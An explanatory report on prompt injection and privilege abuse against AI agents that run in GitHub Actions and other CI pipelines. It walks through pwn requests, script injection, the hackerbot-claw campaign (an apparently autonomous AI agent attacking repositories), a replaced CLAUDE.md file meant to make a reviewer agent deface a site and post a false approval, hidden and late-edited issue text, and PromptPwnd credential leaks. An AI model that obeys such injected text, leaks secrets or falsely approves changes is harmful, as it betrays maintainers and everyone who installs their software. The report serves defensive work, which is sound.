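# Prompt injection and privilege abuse in AI agents that run in CI pipelines

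## What changes when an AI agent runs inside a build pipeline?

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of frequently merging programmers' changes into a shared codebase and testing each change automatically. A CI pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases software whenever something happens in the project's repository, which stores its code and history. Many projects now also run AI agents in their pipelines. These agents are programs built around a large language model that can read a bug report, review a proposed change or write a fix, and they act through tools such as a command line. On a public project, anyone with an account can write the text that the agent reads, and the agent holds credentials that a stranger lacks. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in that text and the model follows them. The usual consequence is privilege abuse, in which the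 agent uses its legitimate permissions to do something that the person who triggered it isn't allowed to do.

### One run, from event to result

Most of the published research concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. *GitHub Actions Security in Python Packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) calls it the dominant CI system for open-source Python. Its central unit is the workflow, a file in the repository that lists tasks and the events that trigger them.

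A contributor to a small Python library might propose a fix by opening a pull request, which is a request that the maintainers merge a set of changes. GitHub treats this as an event and looks for workflow files that name it as a trigger. It finds one that tests the library and starts the workflow's job on a runner, normally a new virtual machine that GitHub supplies, though a project can also host its own. The job runs its steps in order. As GitHub explains, a step is either a script that the maintainers wrote or an action, a reusable component that often comes from someone else. The first step typically uses an action called checkout to copy the code onto the runner, the second installs the library's dependencies, and the third runs the tests. All the steps in a job share one machine, so each can use the files that earlier steps left behind. If a test fails, the job fails, and GitHub shows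 the failure on the pull request.

Besides running tests, workflows can publish releases or add a label whenever someone opens an issue. An issue is a bug report or request, and any user can file one on most public repositories.

GitLab, a rival host, has the same parts under slightly different names. `.gitlab-ci.yml` defines a pipeline of jobs, which runners execute, and pull requests are called merge requests. The workflow token described below corresponds to GitLab's job token, stored secrets to its CI/CD variables, and OIDC tokens to its ID tokens.

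### Tokens, secrets and short-lived identities

GitHub creates a workflow token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, at the start of every job to authorize tasks such as labeling an issue or uploading a release. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes. Maintainers can narrow its access further with a `permissions` entry in the workflow file, for the whole workflow or for individual jobs. For example, a job that files issues can have write access to issues, read access to the code, and no other permissions. GitHub recommends granting only the access a job needs. According to its documentation, an action can access the token even if the workflow never passes the token to it, which is especially important when a job uses actions written by other people.

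The workflow token works only within GitHub, so a job needs credentials from other services to publish a package, deploy to a cloud service or call a commercial AI model. Maintainers commonly store these credentials with GitHub as secrets, which a workflow can request by name. Microsoft lists cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and third-party API keys among the things a runner may receive. Many of these last for months and work from any machine, so a thief can use them long after the job has ended. *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), published by PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, describes how attackers altered workflows in many repositories so that jobs sent stored PyPI tokens to outside servers. The attackers obtained some tokens but do not appear to have used them on PyPI before the registry invalidated them.

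Short-lived identity tokens replace the stored credential. They use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. When a job is ready to publish, it gets a signed statement from GitHub that identifies its repository and workflow. The registry verifies the signature, checks the statement against a rule the maintainers registered beforehand, and returns a credential that soon expires. According to the newsletter Main Branch, the statement can now identify the individual job as well as the workflow. PyPI calls its version Trusted Publishing. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) reports that the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages both adopted it after an exposed API token led to malicious releases in March 2026.

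With OIDC, the pipeline does not have to store a long-lived publishing token that an attacker could steal. But the job can still publish, so an attacker who controls it while it runs can request an identity token just as the legitimate steps do. Similarly, Nesbitt notes that package signing does not help if an attacker compromises the workflow before the package is signed.

### Why a stranger's pull request normally gets no secrets

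Outsiders cannot change a repository directly, so they copy it to their own account (a fork), edit the copy, and open a pull request from it. Testing the change means running it, so a pipeline that tests outside contributions runs strangers' code by design.

With the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the stranger controls the workflow file as well as the code. GitHub takes that file from the merge commit, a trial combination of the proposed change and the existing code, so a pull request can rewrite the instructions for its own test run. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* gives this as the reason for the restrictions on such runs. A run from a fork gets a read-only workflow token and no other secrets, and the project's approval policy may hold it until a maintainer lets it start. The stranger can do almost anything on the runner, but there is little of value there to steal.

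Those restrictions block some harmless tasks. A workflow that labels incoming pull requests, for instance, needs write access but doesn't need to run the code in them. GitHub therefore offers a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which responds to the same events but takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, which outsiders cannot edit. The checkout step also copies that branch unless the maintainers override it. Since only the project's own code runs by default, GitHub grants the job a read/write token and access to secrets.

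Maintainers do override it, for example to test a fork's code against a private package registry that requires a credential. They have the privileged job fetch the fork's version and run it, so a stranger's code runs with the project's credentials. GitHub calls this mistake a "pwn request". It is one form of poisoned pipeline execution, in which an attacker gets a pipeline to run commands by changing what the pipeline reads or builds. The mistake is easy to make. Fiedler and Larson write that the unsafe version of a workflow file differs from the safe one by one line.

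Comments can start workflows as well, and the `issue_comment` trigger carries the same privileges as `pull_request_target`.

| Trigger | What a stranger does to start it | Source of the workflow file | Workflow token | Stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Opens a pull request | The pull request's merge commit | Read-only | Withheld |
| `pull_request_target` | Opens a pull request | The default branch | Read/write, unless the maintainers narrow it | Available |
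| `issue_comment` | Comments on an issue or pull request | The default branch | The repository's token, with whatever scopes the maintainers set | Available |

GitHub has been tightening `pull_request_target` for about a year. Before the change announced in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), a pull request could trigger the workflow file from a branch other than the default, so a vulnerable copy could still run after the maintainers had fixed the default branch. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of the checkout action that blocks fetching a fork's pull request code in these workflows unless the maintainers turn the block off. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced the largest step, which is to block the trigger in public repositories whose maintainers have not explicitly allowed it.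 The December 2 date is a month later than first planned.

The checkout change does not cover `issue_comment`, and the default block applies only to `pull_request_target`. Workflows that respond to new issues or comments, a very common job for AI agents, therefore run as they did before.

### Adding the agent

An ordinary pipeline step runs the commands its author wrote, but in an agentic workflow a language model agent decides some of what the job does while it is running. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic action as a reusable component that invokes such an agent within a workflow. Three of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action and Google's Gemini CLI Action. Wang and colleagues classified 1,033 candidate actions, most of them from the AI section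 of GitHub's marketplace, and counted 160 as agentic. Another 572 used a language model without the power to act, typically just returning text, and 301 used no language model.

In a job that sorts new issues, for example, a stranger files an issue, GitHub starts the workflow, and the runner launches the action. According to Microsoft, Claude Code Action then parses the event, fetches the text of the issue or pull request, builds a prompt around it, connects the tools and calls the model. The model outputs either text or a request to use a tool. The software around the model carries out any tool request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The result may be a label, a comment, an edited file or a new pull request.

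An AI agent in a build pipeline receives text from very different sources. The maintainers write the task, but the agent may also read repository files, comments, logs, the lines a pull request changes and the output of earlier steps. Some agents also load an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md and treat it as guidance from the project's owners. Depending on its configuration, an agent may only be able to post comments and apply labels, or it may be able to edit files, run shell commands and call GitHub's API.

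The agent's tools run with the workflow's authority. The agent can use the job's token, the secrets the job received, and the runner's files and network access. The permissions of the person who opened the issue do not limit it unless the maintainers have added a check. A labelling script also uses the project's token when a stranger opens an issue, but it only applies labels, whatever the issue contains. An agent with the same token can do anything that its tools and the token's scopes permit, and the wording of the issue partly determines what it does.

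AI agents also give projects a reason to run pull requests from forks with access to secrets. An agent normally needs an API key to call its model, and the key is a stored secret, which a fork's `pull_request` run does not get. A project that wants automatic AI review of strangers' pull requests may therefore choose the more privileged trigger, `pull_request_target`. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which ran attacks on real workflows in disposable repositories, calls this trigger the natural configuration for such projects. The researchers themselves switched Google's example workflow to it so that pull requests from forks could reach the secrets.

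A conventional workflow can be safe even when it runs a privileged job on a pull request from a fork. GitHub tells maintainers to make sure that such a job only inspects the fork's code as data and never executes it. An agent that reads a pull request and comments on it follows this rule, but an attacker may still be able to steer it, because a language model can take instructions from text it was only supposed to examine.

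Projects have adopted these agents widely. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched code on GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that reference Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference the Codex Action and 1,600 that reference the Gemini CLI Action. Wang and colleagues searched for workflows that use any of the AI-related actions on their longer list and collected 13,392 from 10,792 repositories. These figures don't measure how many projects are exposed, because a file can reference an agent that runs only after a maintainer approves it, and a code search doesn't show how often a workflow runs, if at all.

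### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Both attacks exploit programs that mix trusted instructions with untrusted content. Programmers largely solved the database problem by sending commands and data separately. Language models cannot separate the two as firmly, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and a model cannot reliably rank instructions by their source (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

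Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its developer's rules. A developer who confuses the two may conclude that prompt injection is the model vendor's problem. But prompt injection usually harms whoever deployed the agent, and the attacker is a third party who only has to write something the agent will read.

Models have improved since Willison wrote. Isbarov and colleagues found that recent models mostly resisted instructions placed in the text of a pull request, while an older, smaller model followed them. This tendency to refuse is useful, but it doesn't enforce a limit as a permission check does. A token without write access cannot be used to change the code, whatever instructions an issue contains.

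An agent can be made to leak data when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In a public project's pipeline, the private data is mainly credentials, since the code is already public. Every issue, comment and pull request from a stranger is untrusted content. The agent can send data out by posting a public comment, and many agents can also make network requests. An agent that answers strangers' issues in public needs the last two properties to do its job, so a maintainer who wants to remove one of the three will look first at the credentials. Even if the other credentials are removed, the agent's own API key is usually still somewhere on the runner.

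The trifecta concerns data theft, but a pipeline agent can do damage without leaking anything. If it has write access, injected text may lead it to approve a malicious change or alter the files that control the build. Microsoft's guidance for these workflows therefore treats the ability to change things as at least as dangerous as the ability to communicate. In an open-source project, the damage can also spread to everyone who installs the next release.

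## How were build pipelines attacked before agents, and what carries over?

Attackers were hijacking build pipelines for years before projects added agents to them. An agent's job has the same triggers and credentials as any other job, so most of the old weaknesses and fixes carry over. The exception is the standard fix for injected text, which protects a shell but not a language model.

### Poisoned pipeline execution

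In 2022, the pipeline security company Cider Security described poisoned pipeline execution, an attack that doesn't require breaking into the build server. OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs common software weaknesses, lists it among the top ten CI/CD security risks.

In the direct form, the attacker edits the pipeline's configuration (on GitHub, the workflow file) by pushing to an unprotected branch or opening a pull request. In the indirect form, the attacker can't change the configuration, for instance because the pipeline always takes it from a protected branch, so they edit a file that the configuration relies on, such as a build script or a test. In the public form, a public repository's pipeline runs unreviewed contributions, so anyone on the internet can poison it, directly or indirectly. Attacking a company's private repository first requires some access to the code.

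The ordinary `pull_request` trigger allows the direct form, but GitHub's restrictions on runs from forks make it nearly worthless to an attacker. With `pull_request_target`, only the indirect form works, and only in jobs that fetch and run the fork's code. This attack is called a pwn request, and GitHub calls it the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents, which are attacks that reach victims through software they depend on.

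### Script injection

An attacker can also run commands on a runner without changing any file that the pipeline executes. Workflow files often contain placeholders for details of the triggering event, such as an issue title or branch name, and GitHub fills these in before the shell starts. If a maintainer has put a placeholder inside a shell command, the shell parses the inserted text as code along with the rest of the command. An attacker who writes shell commands into an issue title can therefore run them with the job's permissions.

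A simple fix is to put the stranger's text in an environment variable and have the command refer to that variable by name, in quotation marks. The shell parses the command before it looks up the value, so it treats the value as data, whatever characters it contains.

The consequences can reach a project's users. Snyk traced the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, to text injected through branch names. According to Trend Micro, script injection triggered the release pipeline of the Python package elementary-data in an April 2026 attack. The pipeline built a malicious package, gave it a genuine signature and published it to PyPI.

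### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In early 2026 an automated attacker used nearly all of these techniques in ten days. The most detailed report is *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), from StepSecurity, a company that sells monitoring software for runners. Sharma reports that a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw scanned public repositories for weak workflows between February 21 and March 2 and attacked at least seven of them. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and it asked for cryptocurrency donations. According to its documentation, it searched for vulnerabilities using an index of 47 patterns.

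Six of the attacks tried to make a runner execute the attacker's code. The remaining one targeted an AI reviewer.

| Project | What carried the attack | What started the job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Altered code for a quality check | Pull request | Code ran, and the attacker stole a workflow token with write access |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Altered version script | Comment | Code ran |
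| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Branch name | Comment | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | File name | Comment | Code probably ran |
| Ambient Code's platform | Replaced instruction file | Pull request | The agent refused |
| Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | Altered setup step | Pull request | The attacker stole a long-lived token and took over the repository |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | Branch name | Pull request | The shell evaluated the name, but the payload failed |

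Sharma concludes that five of the seven targets were compromised. The same article also contains the counts "at least 4" and "at least 6", probably because StepSecurity kept updating it as events unfolded. Trivy's repository was offline at first, and StepSecurity added the details of its takeover in an update. It added RustPython to the list on March 2. The total is six if RustPython's partial execution counts as a success.

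The evidence is also weaker for two of the five. For awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, the build logs show that the altered step ran. For Microsoft and Datadog, Sharma infers execution mainly from pauses of about two and a half minutes in steps that should have finished almost at once. Some support also comes from a later Microsoft job, which failed because the stored branch name had been corrupted, and from Datadog's emergency fixes, which were deployed within nine hours. Datadog restricted the trigger to members and owners, moved event text into environment variables and cut the token's permissions in eight workflow files.

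Trivy suffered far more damage than the others. Its vulnerable workflow held a personal access token, which lets its holder act as a user and keeps working after the job ends. Nineteen minutes after the malicious run, the attacker used the token to push a commit directly to the repository. According to the disclosure by Aqua Security, Trivy's owner, the attacker then made the repository private, deleted the releases between versions 0.27.0 and 0.69.1, and planted a suspicious file in Trivy's extension for code editors. The token stolen from awesome-go could also push commits and merge pull requests, but it was a workflow token, which expires when its job ends. That may be why the awesome-go repository wasn't damaged.

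The tampered Trivy extension contained a prompt injection. Robert, who writes a blog on software operations, describes it as an attempt to turn developers' local AI agents against them. The extension was available for about 34 hours, and Robert found no public sign that the attempt had worked. Aqua removed the vulnerable workflow, restored the repository and republished the latest version of Trivy.

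### The attempt on an AI reviewer

Ambient Code's project used Claude Code to review incoming pull requests automatically. An attacker opened a pull request that replaced the contents of the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, with instructions to deface the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. The attack has the same structure as indirect poisoned pipeline execution, except that the attacker's instructions are meant for a model instead of a shell.

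The project was vulnerable because its workflow used `pull_request_target`, fetched the fork's files, held a token with write access and let any GitHub user start the agent. Sharma notes that Anthropic's documentation warns against letting everyone start the agent and that none of its official examples does so. The run logged a security warning but continued.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, flagged the replaced file as an attack, ignored its instructions and posted a warning to the maintainers. The attacker then opened a second pull request that presented the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. The agent refused that one too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. It also recommended that the maintainers require their own approval for any change to CLAUDE.md.

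The agent's restricted permissions would have limited the damage, though Sharma concludes that the model's detection was the only defense in the campaign that held. According to the same article, the maintainers had allowed the agent only a few commands for viewing pull requests, listing issues and posting comments, so it could not have edited or committed files even if it had been fooled. But it could post comments, so only the model's refusal prevented the false approval. That approval would have been a serious failure in a project where a person merges whatever the agent approves. The evidence that detection works also comes from only two refusals by one model.

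### Campaigns aimed at ordinary workflows

Automation has made it easy to try these attacks on hundreds of projects. HEAL Security describes a campaign that made more than 500 attempts to exploit `pull_request_target`, probably the one researchers track as prt-scan. The attacker used AI tools to adapt the malicious code to each project's programming language. Analysts examined about 450 of the attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the victims were small hobby projects, and they generally lost only temporary workflow tokens. hackerbot-claw was much more successful, presumably because it looked for weak workflows before attacking.

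The criminal group TeamPCP did greater damage between February and May 2026. Google Cloud reports that the group compromised packages on PyPI, npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages) and Docker Hub, sometimes by abusing `pull_request_target` to obtain secrets and write access. The group usually went on to steal more credentials through these packages. Trend Micro attributes the elementary-data attack to the same group.

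On October 29, 2026, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware described another coordinated campaign, which reached public repositories through issues, pull requests and comments. They reported command injection, attempts to extract pipeline data, and evidence that some commands executed. Although outsiders reach agents through the same channels, this campaign belongs with attacks on ordinary workflows rather than with prompt injection against agents.

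In March, the Open Source Security Foundation issued an advisory about hackerbot-claw, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026). It advises maintainers to avoid `pull_request_target`, keep forks' code out of privileged jobs, give tokens the fewest permissions possible, check who is starting a job, and keep outsiders' text out of shell commands. This advice was not new, and the campaign succeeded because well-known projects, including some owned by large companies, had not followed it.

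### GitHub's changes to the trigger

GitHub began changing the defaults in November 2025. It now always takes the `pull_request_target` workflow file from the default branch. It also changed how it protects environments, which are named deployment targets with their own secrets. Maintainers can restrict an environment to certain branches, and GitHub used to check the pull request's source branch against that restriction. Since December 8, 2025, it has instead checked the version of the code that the job runs, which for `pull_request_target` is the default branch. This change was meant to keep pull request workflows from reaching environment secrets unintentionally.

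The new version of the checkout action followed on June 18, 2026. It blocks forks' code in `pull_request_target` jobs and in follow-up jobs that a pull request triggers indirectly. GitHub gave the opt-out a conspicuous name so that reviewers and scanners would notice it. The block covers only the checkout action and only the pull request's own code, so it doesn't stop a script that downloads the code another way or a job that fetches an unrelated untrusted repository.

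The new version would probably have stopped the vulnerable jobs at awesome-go, Trivy, RustPython and Ambient Code if it had been in use in February, since they all fetched a fork's files under `pull_request_target`. It would not have helped Akri, Microsoft or Datadog, whose jobs started from comments, and neither would the default block that GitHub scheduled for December 2.

GitHub scheduled the same protection for older versions of the action on July 16. Workflows that refer to the action by a movable tag, such as the one for version 4, get it automatically, but those that use the hash of an exact commit stay on the old checkout code until someone upgrades them. Robinson still recommends the hash, because it protects workflows from an attacker who takes over an action and moves its tags. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* reports that in a later compromise of Trivy's own GitHub action,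 attackers redirected 76 of its 77 release tags to code that stole credentials.

In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, a summary of its work up to July, GitHub (2026) lists three further controls for pipelines:

- Administrators can set policies on who may start workflows and which triggers are allowed. Unlike the checkout change, these policies can cover comments and issues.
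- Less trusted workflows can no longer write to the cache they share with other workflows. Attackers had used cache poisoning, in which they plant altered files for a more privileged job to reuse, to get from a minor workflow to a project's release credentials.
- A network firewall, still a technical preview in July, records the outside connections that a job makes. It could not yet block them.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that the default protections are moderate and that maintainers still have to turn on the strongest ones. One of these is staged publishing on npm, which holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication step. An attacker who controls the whole pipeline therefore still can't release anything alone. This works equally well whether the attacker got in through a script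 or an agent.

### Syntax and meaning

Shell injection works only if the attacker's text forms valid code where it lands, and a small error can ruin it. At RustPython, the runner's shell started to evaluate the malicious branch name, but an encoded portion failed to decode and the main payload never ran. This strictness also helps defenders, because the shell's grammar determines what is code and what is data. A correctly quoted environment variable therefore protects the command against every possible issue title.

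Prompt injection works through the meaning of the text, so there are no special characters to remove and no equivalent of quoting. Even a misspelled instruction can work. A maintainer can put markers around an issue and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the warning are also text that the model has to interpret. They may make an attack less likely to succeed, but they can't rule it out. Passing the issue through an environment variable protects the shell but not the agent, which has to read the issue to do its job. An issue title with no shell syntax can therefore be dangerous, as it was for Cline, a coding agent whose project suffered an unauthorized release.

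A model can also refuse instructions, as Claude Code did at Ambient Code, whereas a shell runs any valid command it receives. But once a maintainer has checked that a variable is correctly quoted, they can rely on it from then on. One refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the next message, or that the same message will be refused after the project switches to another model.

Most of Robinson's other recommendations apply unchanged to agents because they don't depend on what the attacker writes. For example, if a workflow checks that a commenter is a project member, a stranger's comment won't start either the script or the agent.

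Automatic scanning of workflow files only partly carries over to agents. Sharma argues that a scanner could have flagged the workflow files of every target in the hackerbot-claw campaign before the attacks. For script injection, a scanner can find the flaw itself, which is a placeholder inside a shell command. For an agent, it can find a risky trigger, an excessive permission or a missing check on the user, but it cannot determine from the workflow file whether a given message will make the model follow an attacker's instructions.

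## How does the text of an issue or pull request come to steer an agent?

A scanner can determine whether an outsider's text reaches the model and what the model's output can then affect, though it can't predict whether the model will follow instructions in that text. Wang and colleagues base their study on this idea. They define agentic workflow injection as a flaw in which an outsider's text enters an agent's input and then influences the agent, or later steps in the workflow, under the workflow's authority. They divide it into prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script injection.

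### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script

In prompt-to-agent injection, a stranger's text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools. A typical triage workflow pastes the title and body of a new issue into the same prompt as the maintainers' instructions. If the model mistakes part of the issue for an instruction, the agent can act on it immediately by running a command, editing a file or calling GitHub's API.

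In prompt-to-script injection, the harm happens after the model returns its answer, when an ordinary script uses that answer as if a maintainer had written it. The attack works even if the model has no tools, because the script performs the action with its own permissions.

One of GitHub's official workflow templates asked a model to summarize each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. The model could only return text, but the workflow inserted that text directly into a shell command, which allowed ordinary script injection. An issue that influenced the summary could cause commands to run in a job whose token could write to issues. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary through a quoted variable. Projects that had already copied the old version remained vulnerable until they edited their own files.

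Quoting solves only the part of the problem that involves shell syntax. Google's example workflow for the Gemini CLI Action asked the model to sort a batch of issues and return a list of issue numbers with labels for each. A second job checked the labels and applied them, but it didn't check that each number belonged to the batch. Text in one issue could therefore change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request, even if the model's output was valid data. By the time Google corrected the example, following a report from Wang and colleagues, more than 100 other workflows had adopted it or something close to it.

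### Sources, sinks and guards

Wang and colleagues search for both kinds of flaw with taint analysis, an established method for finding injection bugs. The analysis marks every value an attacker can control as tainted, follows it through the program, and reports it if it reaches a sensitive operation without passing an effective check. Their specification for workflows is T = ⟨Src, Snk, San⟩, where the terms stand for sources, sinks, and sanitizers or guards.

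| Part | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source (Src) | Values an outsider can influence | Issue and pull request titles and bodies, comments, reviews, branch names, commit messages |
| Prompt-to-agent sink (Snk) | Inputs that an agentic action treats as instructions | The prompt fields of the Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI actions |
| Prompt-to-script sink (Snk) | Later operations that use the model's output and can change something | Editing an issue, calling GitHub's API, pushing code |
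| Guard (San) | Checks that stop an outsider from reaching the model | A list of permitted users, a condition on the sender's role, a label that only trusted people apply, a maintainer's approval |

A guard counts only if it keeps outsiders out. A list of permitted users that includes everyone does not count, and neither does a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions.

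The researchers' tool turns each workflow into a graph whose nodes are values and steps. In their notation, u ⇝ v means that data can flow from node u to node v, and τ(u) = ⊤ means that u is tainted. For an AI action A, Prompt(A) is the set of inputs that the model reads as instructions, and Output(A) is the set of values that the model produces. The tool applies five rules:

1. Every value that an outsider can control starts out tainted.
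   u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤
2. Taint spreads wherever the data goes.
   τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤
3. Tainted text in the prompt of an agentic action is a prompt-to-agent flaw. The set Snk_P2A contains the prompt inputs of all agentic actions.
   τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Snk_P2A → P2A
4. If tainted text enters a model's prompt, the model's output is tainted as well.
   τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤
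5. Tainted output that reaches a sensitive operation is a prompt-to-script flaw.
   τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk_P2S → P2S

The tool then looks for guards and discards any path that an outsider can't reach.

The fourth rule is the main departure from ordinary taint analysis, which follows copies of data. An issue can determine a model's answer even when the answer repeats none of the issue's words, so the rule treats every answer the issue could have influenced as tainted. As a result, the tool can flag a workflow whose model would have ignored the attack. When Wang and colleagues turned the rule off, the tool missed every prompt-to-script flaw, which made up 84% of the cases they had confirmed.

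### The Codex issue labeler

Wang and colleagues take their main example from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a workflow called *Issue Labeler* labels new issues. The workflow has two jobs. The first starts when someone opens an issue, and its token can only read the code. This job gives the Codex Action a prompt that describes 24 labels and then includes the issue's number, title and body. Codex must reply with a list of labels in a fixed format. The second job, which has write access to issues, checks that Codex's final message contains a list and adds every label on it to the issue.

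The prompt-to-agent path stays within the first job, where the stranger's issue title and body become part of the prompt for an agent with tools. The prompt-to-script path continues into the second job, where a script reads Codex's final message from the first job's output and edits the issue with a permission that Codex never had.

The `allow-users` setting opened both paths to strangers. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the action normally runs only for people with write access to the repository, and maintainers can use this setting to admit others. The labeler sets it to an asterisk, which admits everyone. OpenAI presumably did this because most people who report problems with Codex have no write access, so the default would have left most new issues unlabeled.

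Other features of the file limit the damage. The issue number comes from GitHub, not the model, so the script can edit only the issue that started the run, which closes the gap in Google's example. The script also passes each label as a separate quoted argument, so the shell doesn't parse it as code. An attacker who controlled Codex's final message could apparently do little in the second job except mislabel the issue. But the script doesn't compare the labels with the 24 in the prompt, and the required format accepts any text as a label. Wang and colleagues recommend checking model output against a strict list of allowed values. OpenAI acknowledged their report, but the researchers don't list the workflow as fixed.

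OpenAI's documentation uses the same two-job design in an example where Codex reviews a pull request and a second job posts the review as a comment. The design limits prompt-to-agent injection because the job that runs the agent can't write to the repository. It does much less against prompt-to-script injection because the second job has write access and acts on whatever the agent returned.

### Who starts the agent

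The Codex labeler allows direct triggering, in which an outsider's own issue, comment or pull request starts the agent and nobody reads the text first. Claude Code Action and the Codex Action block this by default. Anthropic's *Security* (2025) calls the option that admits people without write access a significant security risk and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions. Wang and colleagues found a control over who can start the agent in only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions they examined. The Gemini CLI Action was not among the 21, so its users have to write their own check into the workflow.

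In a maintainer-started run, an outsider writes the text, but someone with authority over the project starts the agent, for instance by mentioning it in a comment or assigning it an issue. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code for issues assigned to it, responds only to users with write access, according to GitHub's *Application card*. This restriction applies to the person who starts the agent, not the person who wrote the issue, so a stranger's text still reaches the agent whenever a maintainer starts the run. The maintainer's own reading of the issue is then an important safeguard, but it works only if the maintainer can see everything the agent will read and the text doesn't change before the agent reads it.

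Hidden text can lead even a careful maintainer to approve an instruction that never appeared on the screen. GitHub displays an issue as a formatted page, which can leave out parts of the underlying source, while the model may receive the source itself. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes research by Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, that hijacked three vendors' agents. ThreatCluster reports that the attacks on Anthropic's and Google's tools needed only visible text from an outsider, but the one on Copilot used hidden text in an issue that a maintainer then assigned to the agent. GitHub at first called this a known problem that it couldn't reproduce, and later paid a $500 bounty for it.

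Vendors try to remove hidden content before the model sees it. GitHub requires all context guiding its hosted agents to be visible, and Copilot filters hidden characters out of issues and comments. Claude Code Action also strips several kinds of hidden content. Anthropic warns that people may find new ways around this filter and advises maintainers to review the raw text of outside contributions before Claude processes it.

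Reading an issue's raw text doesn't protect a maintainer if the text changes afterward. The security researcher adnanthekhan reported such a flaw to GitHub in May 2025, two days after the Copilot agent's public preview began, and describes it in *Copilot or Coconspirator*. An outsider could change an issue in the seconds between a maintainer assigning it to Copilot and Copilot reading it. In his proof of concept, the altered text led Copilot to add a workflow that exposed the repository's secrets and a token with full write access. GitHub already required a maintainer to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered, but the rule didn't cover runs that other people triggered. GitHub fixed that gap within days and the timing flaw in July.

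To guard against late changes, Claude Code Action leaves out comments posted or edited after the event that started the run. But in August 2026 the security company CodeAnt AI reported a way past this cutoff. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the permission check and the cutoff time could come from different events. A collaborator who could manage issues but not change code could therefore get new text into a run that a maintainer had already authorized, and that run could commit and push changes.

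CodeAnt tested this with the action's own code, fake credentials and a local repository. Whenever the late comment got through, Claude copied a value from it into a file, committed the file and pushed it, but it did none of this when the cutoff worked. The comment contained only a value that the maintainer's task told Claude to copy, so even a model that was good at spotting injected instructions would have found none to refuse. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and Jha knew of no confirmed fix as of August 24. He argues that when a maintainer approves a run, the approval has to cover both the person who starts it and the data the agent will read.

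### PromptPwnd

Direct triggering drew press coverage in early December 2025, when the security company Aikido published its disclosure, *PromptPwnd*. In it, Daelman describes workflows that put outsiders' text into a prompt and give the agent privileged tools, so the text can lead the agent to leak secrets or alter the repository. He lists Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference action among the affected tools, in both GitHub and GitLab pipelines.

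The main demonstration concerned Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The workflow passed each issue through environment variables, which is the standard fix for script injection, but the model still read the text. The agent held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. The agent could run only a few commands, but one of them could edit an issue. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and the agent wrote the credentials into the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report, according to Daelman.

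Claude Code and Codex let outsiders trigger them only if maintainers change a setting. Daelman adds that Codex is vulnerable only if maintainers also weaken its default restriction on administrator privileges. OpenAI's labeler kept that restriction, so it was safe by Daelman's standard. Wang and colleagues still count it as vulnerable because they include any case in which an outsider can steer the agent or a later script, even if the only result is a wrong label.

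Aikido is the only source for several of the disclosure's claims, including the best known, that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido did not name the companies, and Daelman writes that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone attacked five large companies. Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, repeats this figure and Google's four-day fix without independent evidence. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* also attributes the findings to Aikido and notes that Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with affected firms.

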